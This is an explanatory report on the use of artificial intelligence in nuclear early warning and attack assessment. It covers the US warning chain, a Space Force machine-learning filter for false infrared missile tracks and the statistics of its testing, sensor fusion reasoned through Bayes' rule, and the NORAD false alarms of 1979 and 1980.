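# Artificial intelligence in intelligence and warning analysis for nuclear command and control

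## How nuclear warning reaches the people who decide

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, help its leader decide on a response, and carry any order to the forces that hold the weapons. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s. Nuclear-armed states now use, or plan to use, machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following written instructions) to sort the satellite, radar and intelligence data that reach the people in command. Most of these states say that a person will keep the decision to use the weapons. Much analysis comes before that decision, and how much of it software should do is a separate question.

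The United States is the best documented case. Its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of roughly 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Other countries build theirs differently. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a simpler and newer system in China, and systems in India and Pakistan that answer to collective bodies and keep their command hubs close to the political centre. The American chain is therefore a fair guide to the kinds of step involved, but not to who takes each step in other countries.

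### From the sensor to the order

Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System first detect a long-range missile by the heat of its burning motor, within minutes of liftoff, and large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it through the middle of its flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

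These sensors send a stream of measurements to computers on the ground, which join them into tracks. A track is a series of detections that the software treats as one moving object. The computers discard tracks with a harmless cause and calculate a path, a point of impact and a time of arrival for the rest. According to Saltini and colleagues, the software automatically raises an alert if the processed data meet a preset criterion, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory.

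Warning crews then check the software's output. In North America the data go to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, in Colorado. The crews' findings are used in attack assessment, which means judging whether an attack is under way and, if so, where it came from, what it is aimed at and how large it is. The American system for this step, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, brings together data from ground and space sensors, including sensors that detect nuclear explosions. It draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, a practice officially called dual phenomenology (Congressional Research Service).

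The process then moves through a series of secure conference calls. Hays (2026) gives the fullest public account in *On the Precipice*, which follows the system through an imagined Russian first strike. The first conferences assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, officers convene a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response. The final conferences oversee the sending of orders. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Each call follows a script. The steps also give people a chance to stop the escalation. In 1979, after a mistake with a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning, officers held a threat assessment conference but did not proceed to a missile attack conference.

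Advisers speak in the conference, but US practice gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds war plans and communication equipment, and the president carries a card of codes that proves his or her identity to the officers on the line. The president chooses among options that planners have prepared in advance, or variants that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. For an attack from another continent, all this has to happen in roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would respond on confirmed warning, after the first explosions, or only once the attack was over. The timing matters to analysts because a president who acts on warning has little evidence besides the sensor track and the assessment that people and software have made of it, whereas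 waiting for explosions would provide better evidence than any track can.

If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and send it simultaneously by radio, satellite, and very low frequency transmissions that reach submarines under water. Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes they hold. Two people must act together at critical points, and most weapons carry electronic locks that open only with an authorised code.

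Intelligence analysts provide a slower stream of information alongside this one. Before any launch, they look for signs that an adversary is getting ready, such as mobile missiles leaving their garrisons, aircraft moving forward, or a change in alert level. This work, called indications and warning, can take days or months. In Hays's scenario, such reports make people throughout the system tense before the satellites detect anything, and they interpret the first ambiguous heat signature with those reports in mind.

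### What the system has to do

The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. It does not specify which of them involve analysis, but they are fairly easy to identify from the chain above.

| Function in the 2022 review | Does it take in analysis? |
|---|---|
| Detection, warning and attack characterization | Yes, from start to finish |
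| Adaptive nuclear planning | Yes: planners need current intelligence on targets and on the other side's forces |
| Decision-making conferencing | In part: the leader hears the assessment here and can question it |
| Receiving and executing presidential orders | Hardly: the work is authentication and transmission |
| Management and direction of forces | Some, mostly about the state's own forces, such as readiness and maintenance |

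A second list of five functions is in circulation: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. It comes from the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* of 2020, though Saltini and colleagues credit it to the 2022 review. The difference between the lists matters here because the Handbook's "situation monitoring" includes the slow stream: it covers field commanders' reports, classified intelligence and open sources as well as sensor data. The review's first function, as plainly worded, concerns an attack that sensors can detect.

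All five functions must meet two demands, which specialists call the always/never rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, in any conditions, including after an enemy has destroyed part of the system. Nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate one by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy describe the two demands as in tension, because each added check against an unauthorised launch, such as a lock, is one more thing that can fail when a real order arrives.

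Neither demand concerns whether the information the president acts on is true. If a warning is false but everyone believes it, and the president orders a strike, the weapons will fire on a valid order. That satisfies both demands but starts a nuclear war by mistake. The protection against this lies earlier in the process, in the sensors, software, crews and conferences.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

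Much of the software in question is some form of classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category. An email spam filter is one example. Its makers train it on many messages that people have already labelled as spam or genuine, and it learns patterns that separate the two. It then gives each new message a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more like spam. Someone must also set a threshold, the score above which the filter moves a message to the junk folder.

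If a spam filter's threshold is 0.90, a genuine invoice that scores 0.93 goes to the junk folder. This is a false positive, an alarm with no real event behind it. A scam that scores 0.60 reaches the inbox, which is a false negative, a real event that raises no alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would let the invoice through, but also a scam that scored 0.94 and that the old setting would have caught. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both at once takes a better classifier or more information about each message.

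A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the messages that a well-calibrated spam filter scores at 0.9 are spam. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated, so a high score may be much less reliable than it looks. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A filter trained on last year's scams may miss a new kind, and there may be no sign of the error in its scores.

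Missile warning sorts signals into roughly two categories, "missile" and "not a missile", and neither kind of error is tolerable. A false negative can deprive a country's leader of the time to respond, and a false positive can start the chain of conferences when there is no missile. Email users can look in the junk folder and learn from a spam filter's mistakes, and the filter's makers have millions of real scams to train on. Warning crews have plenty of real launches to study, including tests and space rockets, but no example of a large nuclear attack.

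### Three kinds of software under one name

Public discussion tends to call all of this "AI", which obscures a difference that matters for safety. The older kind is rule-based, meaning that the computer follows instructions written by engineers, such as "if the heat exceeds this value and the path curves like this, then raise an alert". Such automation is as old as the warning system. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network linked radar stations to control centres through one of the first computer networks, and radars for ballistic missiles followed in the early 1960s. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile warning still relies on rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators validate the result.

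A machine learning model derives its rule from training data instead of having a person write it. In deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress in recognising images and signals, the rule is spread over many layers of simple calculating units. Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output. A trained classifier whose settings no longer change can be just as repeatable, but a deep network's behaviour is harder to predict. An engineer can read a written rule and work out in advance what it will do with an odd case, but mostly has to run a deep network on that case to find out.

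Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from data, but they generate text instead of choosing a category, so they can summarise reports, answer questions or propose courses of action. They can also produce fluent but false statements. These errors are harder to count than false alarms because there is no single threshold to adjust and often no agreed right answer to check against.

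### What is known to be in use

In February 2025 about thirty specialists from government, research institutes and foundations met for an unclassified workshop in Washington. The organisers' account, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), reports that they agreed AI is already part of American nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The AI it describes as in use is "classic AI", meaning rule-based programs, for jobs such as fusing data from several command centres. On machine learning it says only "likely exploring", and it leaves open whether generative models, which include language models, have any role. Participants with government experience added that much of the equipment is too old to support modern AI.

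The participants also ranked early warning among the lower-stakes places to use AI, below planning, targeting and decision support. This seems to understate the risk. By their own test, AI is safer where there is no time pressure and people can check the output, and missile warning has about as much time pressure as any job in the system. The ranking makes sense for old, well-understood rules backed by a crew, but it should not carry over to a learned model that takes over the same job.

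There is some evidence of newer methods in related systems. Mishra and Reiner list NORAD's Pathfinder under machine learning. The tool merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Their source is a 2021 news report, and merging feeds for air defence is quite different from assessing a nuclear attack.

The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the defence magazine War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so an intelligence tool that the Pentagon buys for ordinary operations can shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, even if no one has started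 a nuclear AI project.

This account relies on a limited public record. The government classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems for nuclear use, its official information on alert levels, and its procedures for passing on command if ground centres fail. Details of the modern weapon locks are also unavailable, and Hays points out that older editions of the *Nuclear Matters Handbook* contained more detail about launch messages than the current one does. The Congressional Research Service's description of the attack assessment system gives no error rate for any part of it.

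The remaining sources are policy documents, testimony to Congress, budget papers and audits, manufacturers' publicity, declassified files on old incidents, and the work of outside analysts who piece these together. Commanders testify partly to win funding, and manufacturers want to sell their products. The analysts are often guessing, and the better ones admit it. Saltini and colleagues write that they "connected the dots" from open sources. They judge that a naval data link will probably include AI in its next version, while acknowledging that its maker does not mention AI. They also take agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories as a sign that advanced AI is probably entering NC3 already. That inference is weak, because the laboratories do research and look after warheads but do not run the warning system. Agreement among the primers by Cortino and Murphy,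 by Mishra and Reiner, and by Saltini and colleagues is not independent confirmation, since all three come from one think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology.

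## Filtering false missile tracks from infrared satellites

Space Force officials have published a few test figures, dating from 2023, for a machine learning filter meant to remove false missile tracks from infrared satellite data. These satellites usually give the earliest sign of a launch, so a mistake at this step can carry through to all the later steps of missile warning. The figures are enough to work out what the filter would change for a warning crew and how much its test proved.

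### From a hot spot to a track

A missile's motor burns for only a few minutes. During that time, infrared sensors 22,300 miles up detect its hot exhaust against the background of the Earth, according to the U.S. Space Force's fact sheet on the 2nd Space Warning Squadron. At that height, a satellite stays above the same part of the globe. The scanning sensor that the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) uses for strategic warning is three times as sensitive as the sensor on the older Defense Support Program satellites and revisits each spot twice as often, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. The Space Force retired the last two of those older satellites in September 2026, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

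The details of the processing are classified, but the general method is much the same for any sensor that follows moving objects. Each sweep produces a grid of brightness readings. Software on the ground subtracts the normal brightness of each patch of the Earth and keeps the points that exceed a preset level, which are called detections. A single detection could have many causes, so the software calculates how far a missile could travel before the next sweep and searches that area for another detection. After several sweeps it has a track, with a speed, a direction and a record of how the brightness changed.

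Other hot or bright sources can pass through the same steps. Albon notes that the Defense Support Program's sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the Soviet satellite system's best-known false alarm, in 1983. Fires and clouds do not move like missiles, but a small error in where the satellite is pointing can make a stationary source appear to drift. The software can also join flashes from separate sources into a path that no object followed.

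John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, which is developing the filter, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. A sensor sensitive enough to detect dimmer missile motors can also pick up dimmer fires. The Space Force still has good reason to want the extra sensitivity. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes a warning from Congress's auditors that current satellites may be unable to give effective warning of some newer missiles.

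Crews then judge the tracks that remain. Most of the real ones are tests, space launches or missiles fired in regional wars, not attacks on the United States. In May 2025, for example, crews at the Missile Warning Center in Colorado gave the first notification of the fighting between India and Pakistan, according to *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (2026), an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS. A filter that separates real tracks from false ones does not show whom a missile threatens, which is determined in attack assessment.

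There is very little public evidence on how crews compare with the software they use. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* profiles an operator in a mobile warning unit who beat an automated task every time, improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile is meant to praise her, and it gives neither the task nor the number of attempts, but it is still a reason not to assume that the automated step is always better.

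### The false-track project

In 2022, Space Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Space Force's equipment, held an internal competition for ideas that would help if a war began that night. The winning proposal, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, came from a team led by Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the infrared warning systems. It won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget. The fullest official account is *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023).

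According to McCorvey's team, the Space Force was following over 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for each real one. The team expected the number of tracks to grow as the Space Force added satellites and as conflicts multiplied. It used logs from actual operations to build a classifier that works without changes to the existing processing software. The classifier analyses dozens of features of each new track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and labels the track real or false in real time.

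The classifier weighs many features together, which works better than relying on one. A fire may be as bright as a rocket motor, but it stays in place and can burn for hours. A missile gains height and speed, then goes dark when its motor cuts out. A drifting false track might briefly match a missile on one of these measures and still look wrong on the rest.

The developers ran a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks. Sodders reports that the algorithms cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event. Reim specifies in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the figure applies to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above the same part of the Earth. There is no published result for the SBIRS sensors on satellites in highly elliptical orbits.

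The filter has been tested, and the Space Force planned to accept it for operational use by the end of March 2025. As of October 2026, neither the service nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced its acceptance, which is weak evidence that it was not accepted. Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of another SBIRS upgrade, a set of mobile ground stations, on 25 April 2025, but it might not issue a press release for a small software addition. The command may have installed the filter without announcing it, delayed it, or moved the work into the newer ground system described below.

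### What an 80% cut means for a crew

With 1,200 false alarms for each real event, 6,500 tracks a month would include about 5.4 real events. The crews would face a new track roughly every seven minutes, day and night, and a real one every five or six days.

Removing 80% of the false tracks leaves about 1,300 a month, or one every 33 minutes, which saves a lot of work. But about 240 false tracks remain for each real one, so real events rise from about 0.08% to only 0.4% of the tracks that crews see. Someone who dismissed every track without looking would still be right more than 99% of the time. The filter would have to remove about 99.9% of the false tracks to leave equal numbers of real and false ones.

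These results follow from the Space Force's figures, but 5.4 real events a month is hard to reconcile with other counts. The Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events in about two years, according to DVIDS, or roughly 320 a month. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reports that General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, said his command had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At 5.4 a month, that many launches would take almost 170 years. In Futurism's *Tracking Missiles*, a Lockheed Martin executive gave an older estimate of more than 1,000 ballistic missile launches a year worldwide, or over 80 a month.

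The Space Force has not explained what it counts as a "real event". It may count a salvo of fifty missiles once, or leave out short-range missiles. The totals of 6,500 and 1,200 may also come from different processing stages. They cover different periods too, and the Missile Warning Center reported a 76% surge in operations during its two-year period, but that is too small to explain a sixtyfold gap. The published ratio implies a share of 0.4%, but the true share could therefore be much higher.

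### How much a test without misses proves

"No real event discarded" is weak evidence of a near-zero miss rate if the test included few real tracks. The Space Force has not published how many it included. If the test set had the same mix as daily operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones.

If the filter wrongly discards a fraction *p* of real tracks, its chance of keeping all 83 is (1 − *p*)^83. For a filter that loses one real track in a hundred, this chance is 43%, so such a filter could easily have passed the test. The chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 3.5%, so the test does not rule out a miss rate of up to about 3.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

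The answer looks quite different if the Missile Warning Center's count is more accurate. The table below shows the same calculations for both counts, keeping the total at 6,500 tracks a month.

| | One real track per 1,200 false | 320 real tracks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Real tracks a month | 5.4 | 320 |
| Real share before the filter | 0.08% | 4.9% |
| Real share after the filter | 0.4% | 21% |
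| Real tracks in a test of 100,000 | 83 | about 4,900 |
| Highest miss rate the test allows | 3.6% | 0.06% |
| Misses a year at that rate | about 2 | about 2 |

The last row is the same in both columns because 100,000 tracks amount to about 15 months of work, whatever share of them is real. A filter that makes no mistakes in those 15 months could still average about two mistakes a year in the long run.

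This assumes that the test set had the same mix of real and false tracks as the system sees in operation. The developers could have added real tracks from the archives, which would make the result stronger. With 10,000 real tracks and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.03%.

The developers could also have chosen the threshold using the same tracks on which they reported the result. If they set it just below the lowest-scoring real track and counted the false tracks below it, they would have no misses by construction. But the next real track would be as likely to rank lowest as any of the 83 before it, so it would have about one chance in 84 of scoring below them all, giving an expected miss rate of up to 1.2%. Sodders does not report whether the developers set the threshold on one group of tracks and measured the errors on another, which is good practice.

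A warning system can still detect an attack after missing one track, because a large attack would involve many missiles, more than one satellite would probably detect them, and radars would search for them later in flight. But these extra chances help only if the errors are independent. If the filter discards a missile's track because the training data included nothing similar, it may also discard the tracks of every other missile of that type.

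### Moving the threshold

The published result is for one filter setting. A higher threshold would remove more false tracks but also more real ones. The Space Force has not published results for other settings, so an invented example illustrates the trade-off.

In this hypothetical example, the scores of false tracks form a bell curve, the scores of real tracks form another with the same spread, and the centres of the two curves are four standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre.) This would be a very good classifier. The example also assumes 5.4 real events a month, as the Space Force's ratio implies.

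| False tracks removed | False tracks left each month | Real tracks missed | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,250 | 0.003% | nearly 500 years |
| 80% | 1,300 | 0.08% | 19 years |
| 95% | 325 | 0.9% | 20 months |
| 99% | 65 | 4.7% | 4 months |

Filtering out 80% of false tracks instead of 50% spares the crew almost 2,000 tracks a month, and misses are still very rare. Going from 95% to 99% spares it only 260 and makes misses five times as frequent. The right setting depends on how many false tracks a crew can check properly and how bad it would be to lose a real one, neither of which an engineer can determine from the classifier.

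The table also makes misses look more predictable than they are. Misses occur in the tail of the bell curve, where a few real missiles look very unlike the rest, and real data may not follow a bell curve there. A handful of odd missiles could make the 80% setting miss much more often than once in 19 years. To find out, developers would need many examples of real missiles that look like false tracks, but such examples are scarce almost by definition.

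The software would make fewer errors of both kinds if it could wait for more detections, since an object's path is clearer from ten detections than from three. But waiting uses up warning time. McCorvey told Sodders that the data must be processed "in the blink of an eye" and that data that arrive too late are worthless. The filter therefore has to sort many tracks while they are still short.

### Whether crews still see the rejected tracks

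The Space Force and its contractor differ in how they describe what the filter will show operators. McCorvey's team proposed to reduce the false events "presented to operators", and McCorvey wanted to minimise what operators read and evaluate, so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system will still show operators the tracks that do not seem like real missiles, and that the operators will decide. He added that he had never heard of replacing the human in such a task.

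Both accounts could be true if the filter has two thresholds. It would hide tracks with very low scores, show doubtful ones with a warning label, and pass on the rest as usual. Stengel would then be describing only the doubtful group. Alternatively, the software may hide nothing and only sort or label the list. In that case, the 80% cut refers to the tracks that crews have to take seriously, and it saves time only if they give the labelled ones less attention.

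Whether the filter hides tracks or only labels them matters a good deal for safety. If it hides a real track, the crew cannot correct the mistake from its own screen, and part of the judgement has in effect been automated. If it only labels a real track as false, the missile is missed only if the crew also makes a mistake. The zero-miss result would therefore be reassuring for a tool that labels tracks, but it is weak evidence for the safety of one that hides them.

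Other Space Force work leans towards hiding some items from operators. The service runs a laboratory where companies develop software for infrared warning data. Its leader, identified as Clark in Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs to Bridge Tech Gaps*, asked how to give work to a "virtual operator" that could remove low-priority items and leave the important ones to people. Payload does not report a finished product. The laboratory also gives companies unclassified synthetic data, which lets more developers work on the software without seeing the secret satellite reports, but a filter that works on synthetic tracks would still need testing on real ones.

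### FORGE, the new ground system

The false-track filter was meant for the existing SBIRS ground stations, and the Space Force is now replacing their processing software. The new ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), has four parts: a common computing framework, the data processing software, a command-and-control system for the satellites, and the ground stations that receive their signals. Space Systems Command split the work this way after the design's complexity caused trouble in development, according to DefenseScoop.

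A new system is needed largely because of the volume of data. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages the programme, told Sodders that the old system alone could not process all the data from satellites planned for lower orbits. FORGE should also combine satellite and radar data. By Stengel's reasoning, more satellites and more sensitive processing will produce more false tracks, so FORGE will probably need a good filter even more than SBIRS did.

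Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado formally accepted FORGE's second delivery on 23 September 2025, bringing the new data processing into the squadron's missile warning work. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron keeps the round-the-clock watch on which the country relies, and Sodders reported that FORGE would support that mission by early 2027, so the September acceptance did not cover all American missile warning. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports that FORGE later added data from a wide-field-of-view satellite, but the claim comes from Firefly.

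Sources disagree on whether FORGE uses machine learning. Matt McHugh of SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the processing software, said that the software delivers "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level. He also said that it dramatically increases the system's sensitivity, so that crews can detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

None of the official accounts cited here describes FORGE as using machine learning. Space Operations Command mentions speed, accuracy, protection against cyberattack and more automation. Space Systems Command lists better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Neither Sodders's feature nor HigherGov's *Next-Gen OPIR -- Ground*, a commercial site's summary of FORGE's 2025 budget, mentions machine learning.

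As a senior technical adviser on the programme, McHugh is in a position to know. SciTec also had a reason to make the software sound advanced, since it had announced ten days earlier that another company intended to buy it. His phrase could refer to a learned filter for tracks, or only to tools that clean up the images before any track exists. For now, the use of machine learning in FORGE, a system already in operation, is a contractor's claim. Neither SciTec nor the Space Force has published a false-track rate or a miss rate for it.

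The closest thing to an official statement concerns a related programme. HigherGov's *Next Generation OPIR* summarises a 2026 budget request for $189.6 million in research and development, which is separate from FORGE's budget line. It describes work to combine data from SBIRS and newer sensors, with a focus on automation and machine learning to manage operators' mental workload.

### Alerts that come with a confidence score

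The Pentagon is also looking for software that would give each alert a confidence level. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose an AI tool for identifying space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the tool should combine radar, satellite imagery, other sensor data and classified reports, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. It should work whether an analyst acts on each alert, a person supervises and can step in, or the process is automated. No such system is in service.

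Bidders should show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Military Times reports no limit on missed events and no test of whether the scores are calibrated. Calibration is hard here because real events are rare. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false examples so it has enough real ones to learn from. On that balanced set, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the track is real.

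In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 1,200 that a track is real, or a probability of about 0.7%. Developers can correct the scores if they know the true mix of tracks. At the Missile Warning Center's rate of 320 real events in 6,500 tracks, the corrected probability would be about 32%.

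## Combining sensors into an attack assessment

Even a well-filtered infrared track comes from only one kind of sensor, so before NORAD reports an attack, its crews look for the same missile in other data, above all radar. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture, shows more precisely where missiles are going. It can also show whether the missiles exist, but only if the sensors do not share errors.

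### Matching reports in time and place

An infrared satellite measures the direction of a hot object but not its distance. Two satellites viewing a missile from different angles can fix its position, and a single satellite can estimate it by assuming that the missile climbs in a typical way. Once the motor burns out, the missile coasts, and software can calculate the rest of its path from its position and velocity at that point.

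This predicts when and where the missile will rise above a radar's horizon. The software searches a region around that point, called a gate, for a radar detection. An intercontinental missile is travelling at roughly 7 kilometres a second when its engines burn out, so a 1% error in its estimated speed shifts the prediction by about 21 kilometres after five minutes. A one-second difference between the two sensors' clocks adds another 7 kilometres. The gate has to be wide enough to allow for such errors.

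If a radar track lies in the gate and moves as predicted, the software joins the two tracks. Radar measures distance directly, so the joined track gives a better estimate of the point of impact. Repeating these steps for every missile gives the number of missiles, their origins and their likely targets.

A wide gate also lets in unrelated objects. Suppose a radar is following ten satellites and pieces of debris, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lying in the gate of any given false infrared track. Radar would then seem to confirm about 1% of false tracks, or about 65 accidental matches a month with the 6,500 monthly infrared tracks that the Space Force reported. Checking speed and direction as well as position would remove most of these matches, but stricter tests also reject some true ones.

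People make the final assessment. In a 1978 memo to President Carter, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, national security adviser Brzezinski counted seven false alarms since the first missile warning radars started work in 1960. Each time, NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in the warning.

### Dual phenomenology and Bayes' rule

According to Hays, the Defense Department issued guidance on dual phenomenology after false warnings in 1979 and 1980. Dual phenomenology is the use of two sources that work on different physical principles. Infrared and radar make a good pair because they have different weaknesses. For example, a cloud can reflect sunlight into an infrared sensor, but it does not return a radar echo like a missile's.

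Bayes' rule shows how much each new report should change the odds of an attack:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if there is an attack, divided by the probability of getting it if there is none.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an attack at a given moment are one to a million. An infrared system reports every real attack, but it also gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000. A radar has the same detection and false-alarm rates, and its errors are independent of the infrared system's.

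- After the infrared report, the odds are 1/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1/1,000.
- After the radar report, they are 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1, or even odds.

Counting cases gives the same result. In a million occasions with no attack, the infrared system would give 1,000 false alarms, and the radar would also give a false alarm in one of those cases. Attacks are so rare in this example that even when two very good sensors both signal one, there is only about an even chance that it is real.

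Now suppose that both reports pass through one model, and that whenever it mistakes harmless infrared data for an attack, it also mistakes the radar data for one. All 1,000 false infrared alarms then come with a false radar alarm. The radar report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at one to a thousand. The display would still show two sensors in agreement, and an officer who thought they were independent would put the odds a thousand times too high.

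Even a small overlap in the sensors' errors makes the combined assessment much less reliable. The table keeps the same numbers but varies how many false infrared alarms have a cause that also produces a false radar alarm.

| False infrared alarms with a shared cause | Likelihood ratio of the radar report | Odds of attack after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | even |
| 1% | 91 | 1 to 11 |
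| 10% | 9.9 | 1 to 101 |
| All | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

The starting odds of an attack also matter. If a crisis has raised them to 1 to 1,000, two independent reports bring them to 1,000 to 1, while two reports that share one error bring them to even. Officers could then judge an attack as likely as not because of a software error they would rightly dismiss on a quiet day.

It is also evidence when a sensor detects nothing. If a radar detects 99% of real attacks and finds nothing once the missiles should be in range, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100. Before the missiles would have risen above the radar's horizon, the lack of a detection is not evidence either way. It is also weaker evidence against an attack from the south because, as Hays points out, the United States no longer has the south-facing warning radars it once ran in Texas and Georgia.

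### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on live warning displays. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that it showed up at four command centres at once, so it did not seem to be a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board.

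The false warning on all four displays came from computers at NORAD, which sent it to the other centres, as the National Security Archive explains in its introduction to the declassified files. The displays' agreement was therefore no stronger evidence of an attack than a single report. Officers discovered the mistake when they checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no attack.

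Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates on how the warning reached the White House. According to Gates, William Odom, a military aide, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details may be off.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, a note from 21 November, recommended showing Carter the defense secretary's longer explanation "if only for the record". Moscow was more worried, even though the mistake had been found quickly in Colorado. Brezhnev (1979), in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, complained that the false signal had put American forces on alert and was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

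A faulty multiplexer in NORAD's computer system caused three false warnings in two weeks in 1980, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. A multiplexer puts several streams of data onto one line. The first warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and officers recognised it at once as an error. The second, on 3 June, lasted about 30 minutes.

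By the usual account, the device regularly sent test messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and a failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Officers became suspicious because the numbers on the displays kept changing and differed between command centres. The sensors again showed no attack. Even so, B-52 crews started their engines during the June alarms, according to Time.

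After the alarm of 3 June, engineers changed the computer program to detect the error if it happened again. A similar error occurred three days later, and the new code did not immediately catch it. Senators Hart and Goldwater then investigated the two June alarms, and Brown brought in a task force of computer and communications experts.

In both years the sensors worked properly. The false missiles came from the equipment that combined and passed on their data, so a better filter for infrared tracks would not have helped. Officers needed to see the sensor data without going through the faulty computers. A fusion model that replaced the separate sensor reports with a single picture would leave officers no way to do this.

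According to Time, Brown admitted to Carter that automated parts of the system might give misleading indications "from time to time", but he saw no chance of irreversible action on ambiguous computer data. He may have been right about ambiguous data, but the 1979 training scenario is more troubling because it was a coherent picture of a large attack. By Brzezinski's count, the system had produced seven false alarms in about 18 years. It then produced at least four in seven months, so the false-alarm rate in one period can be a poor guide to the rate in the next.

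### What machine learning could take over

No step described in this section is publicly known to use machine learning in nuclear warning today. Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to help separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths among other objects.

Matching tracks is probably the job best suited to a learned model. A model could learn that a certain radar tends to overestimate distance at certain times of day, and narrow the gate to match. Developers could check its matches against space launches and announced missile tests, whose real paths they know. They have no such check for a hundred missiles rising close together, when a few wrong matches could change the missile count and so the apparent scale of the attack.

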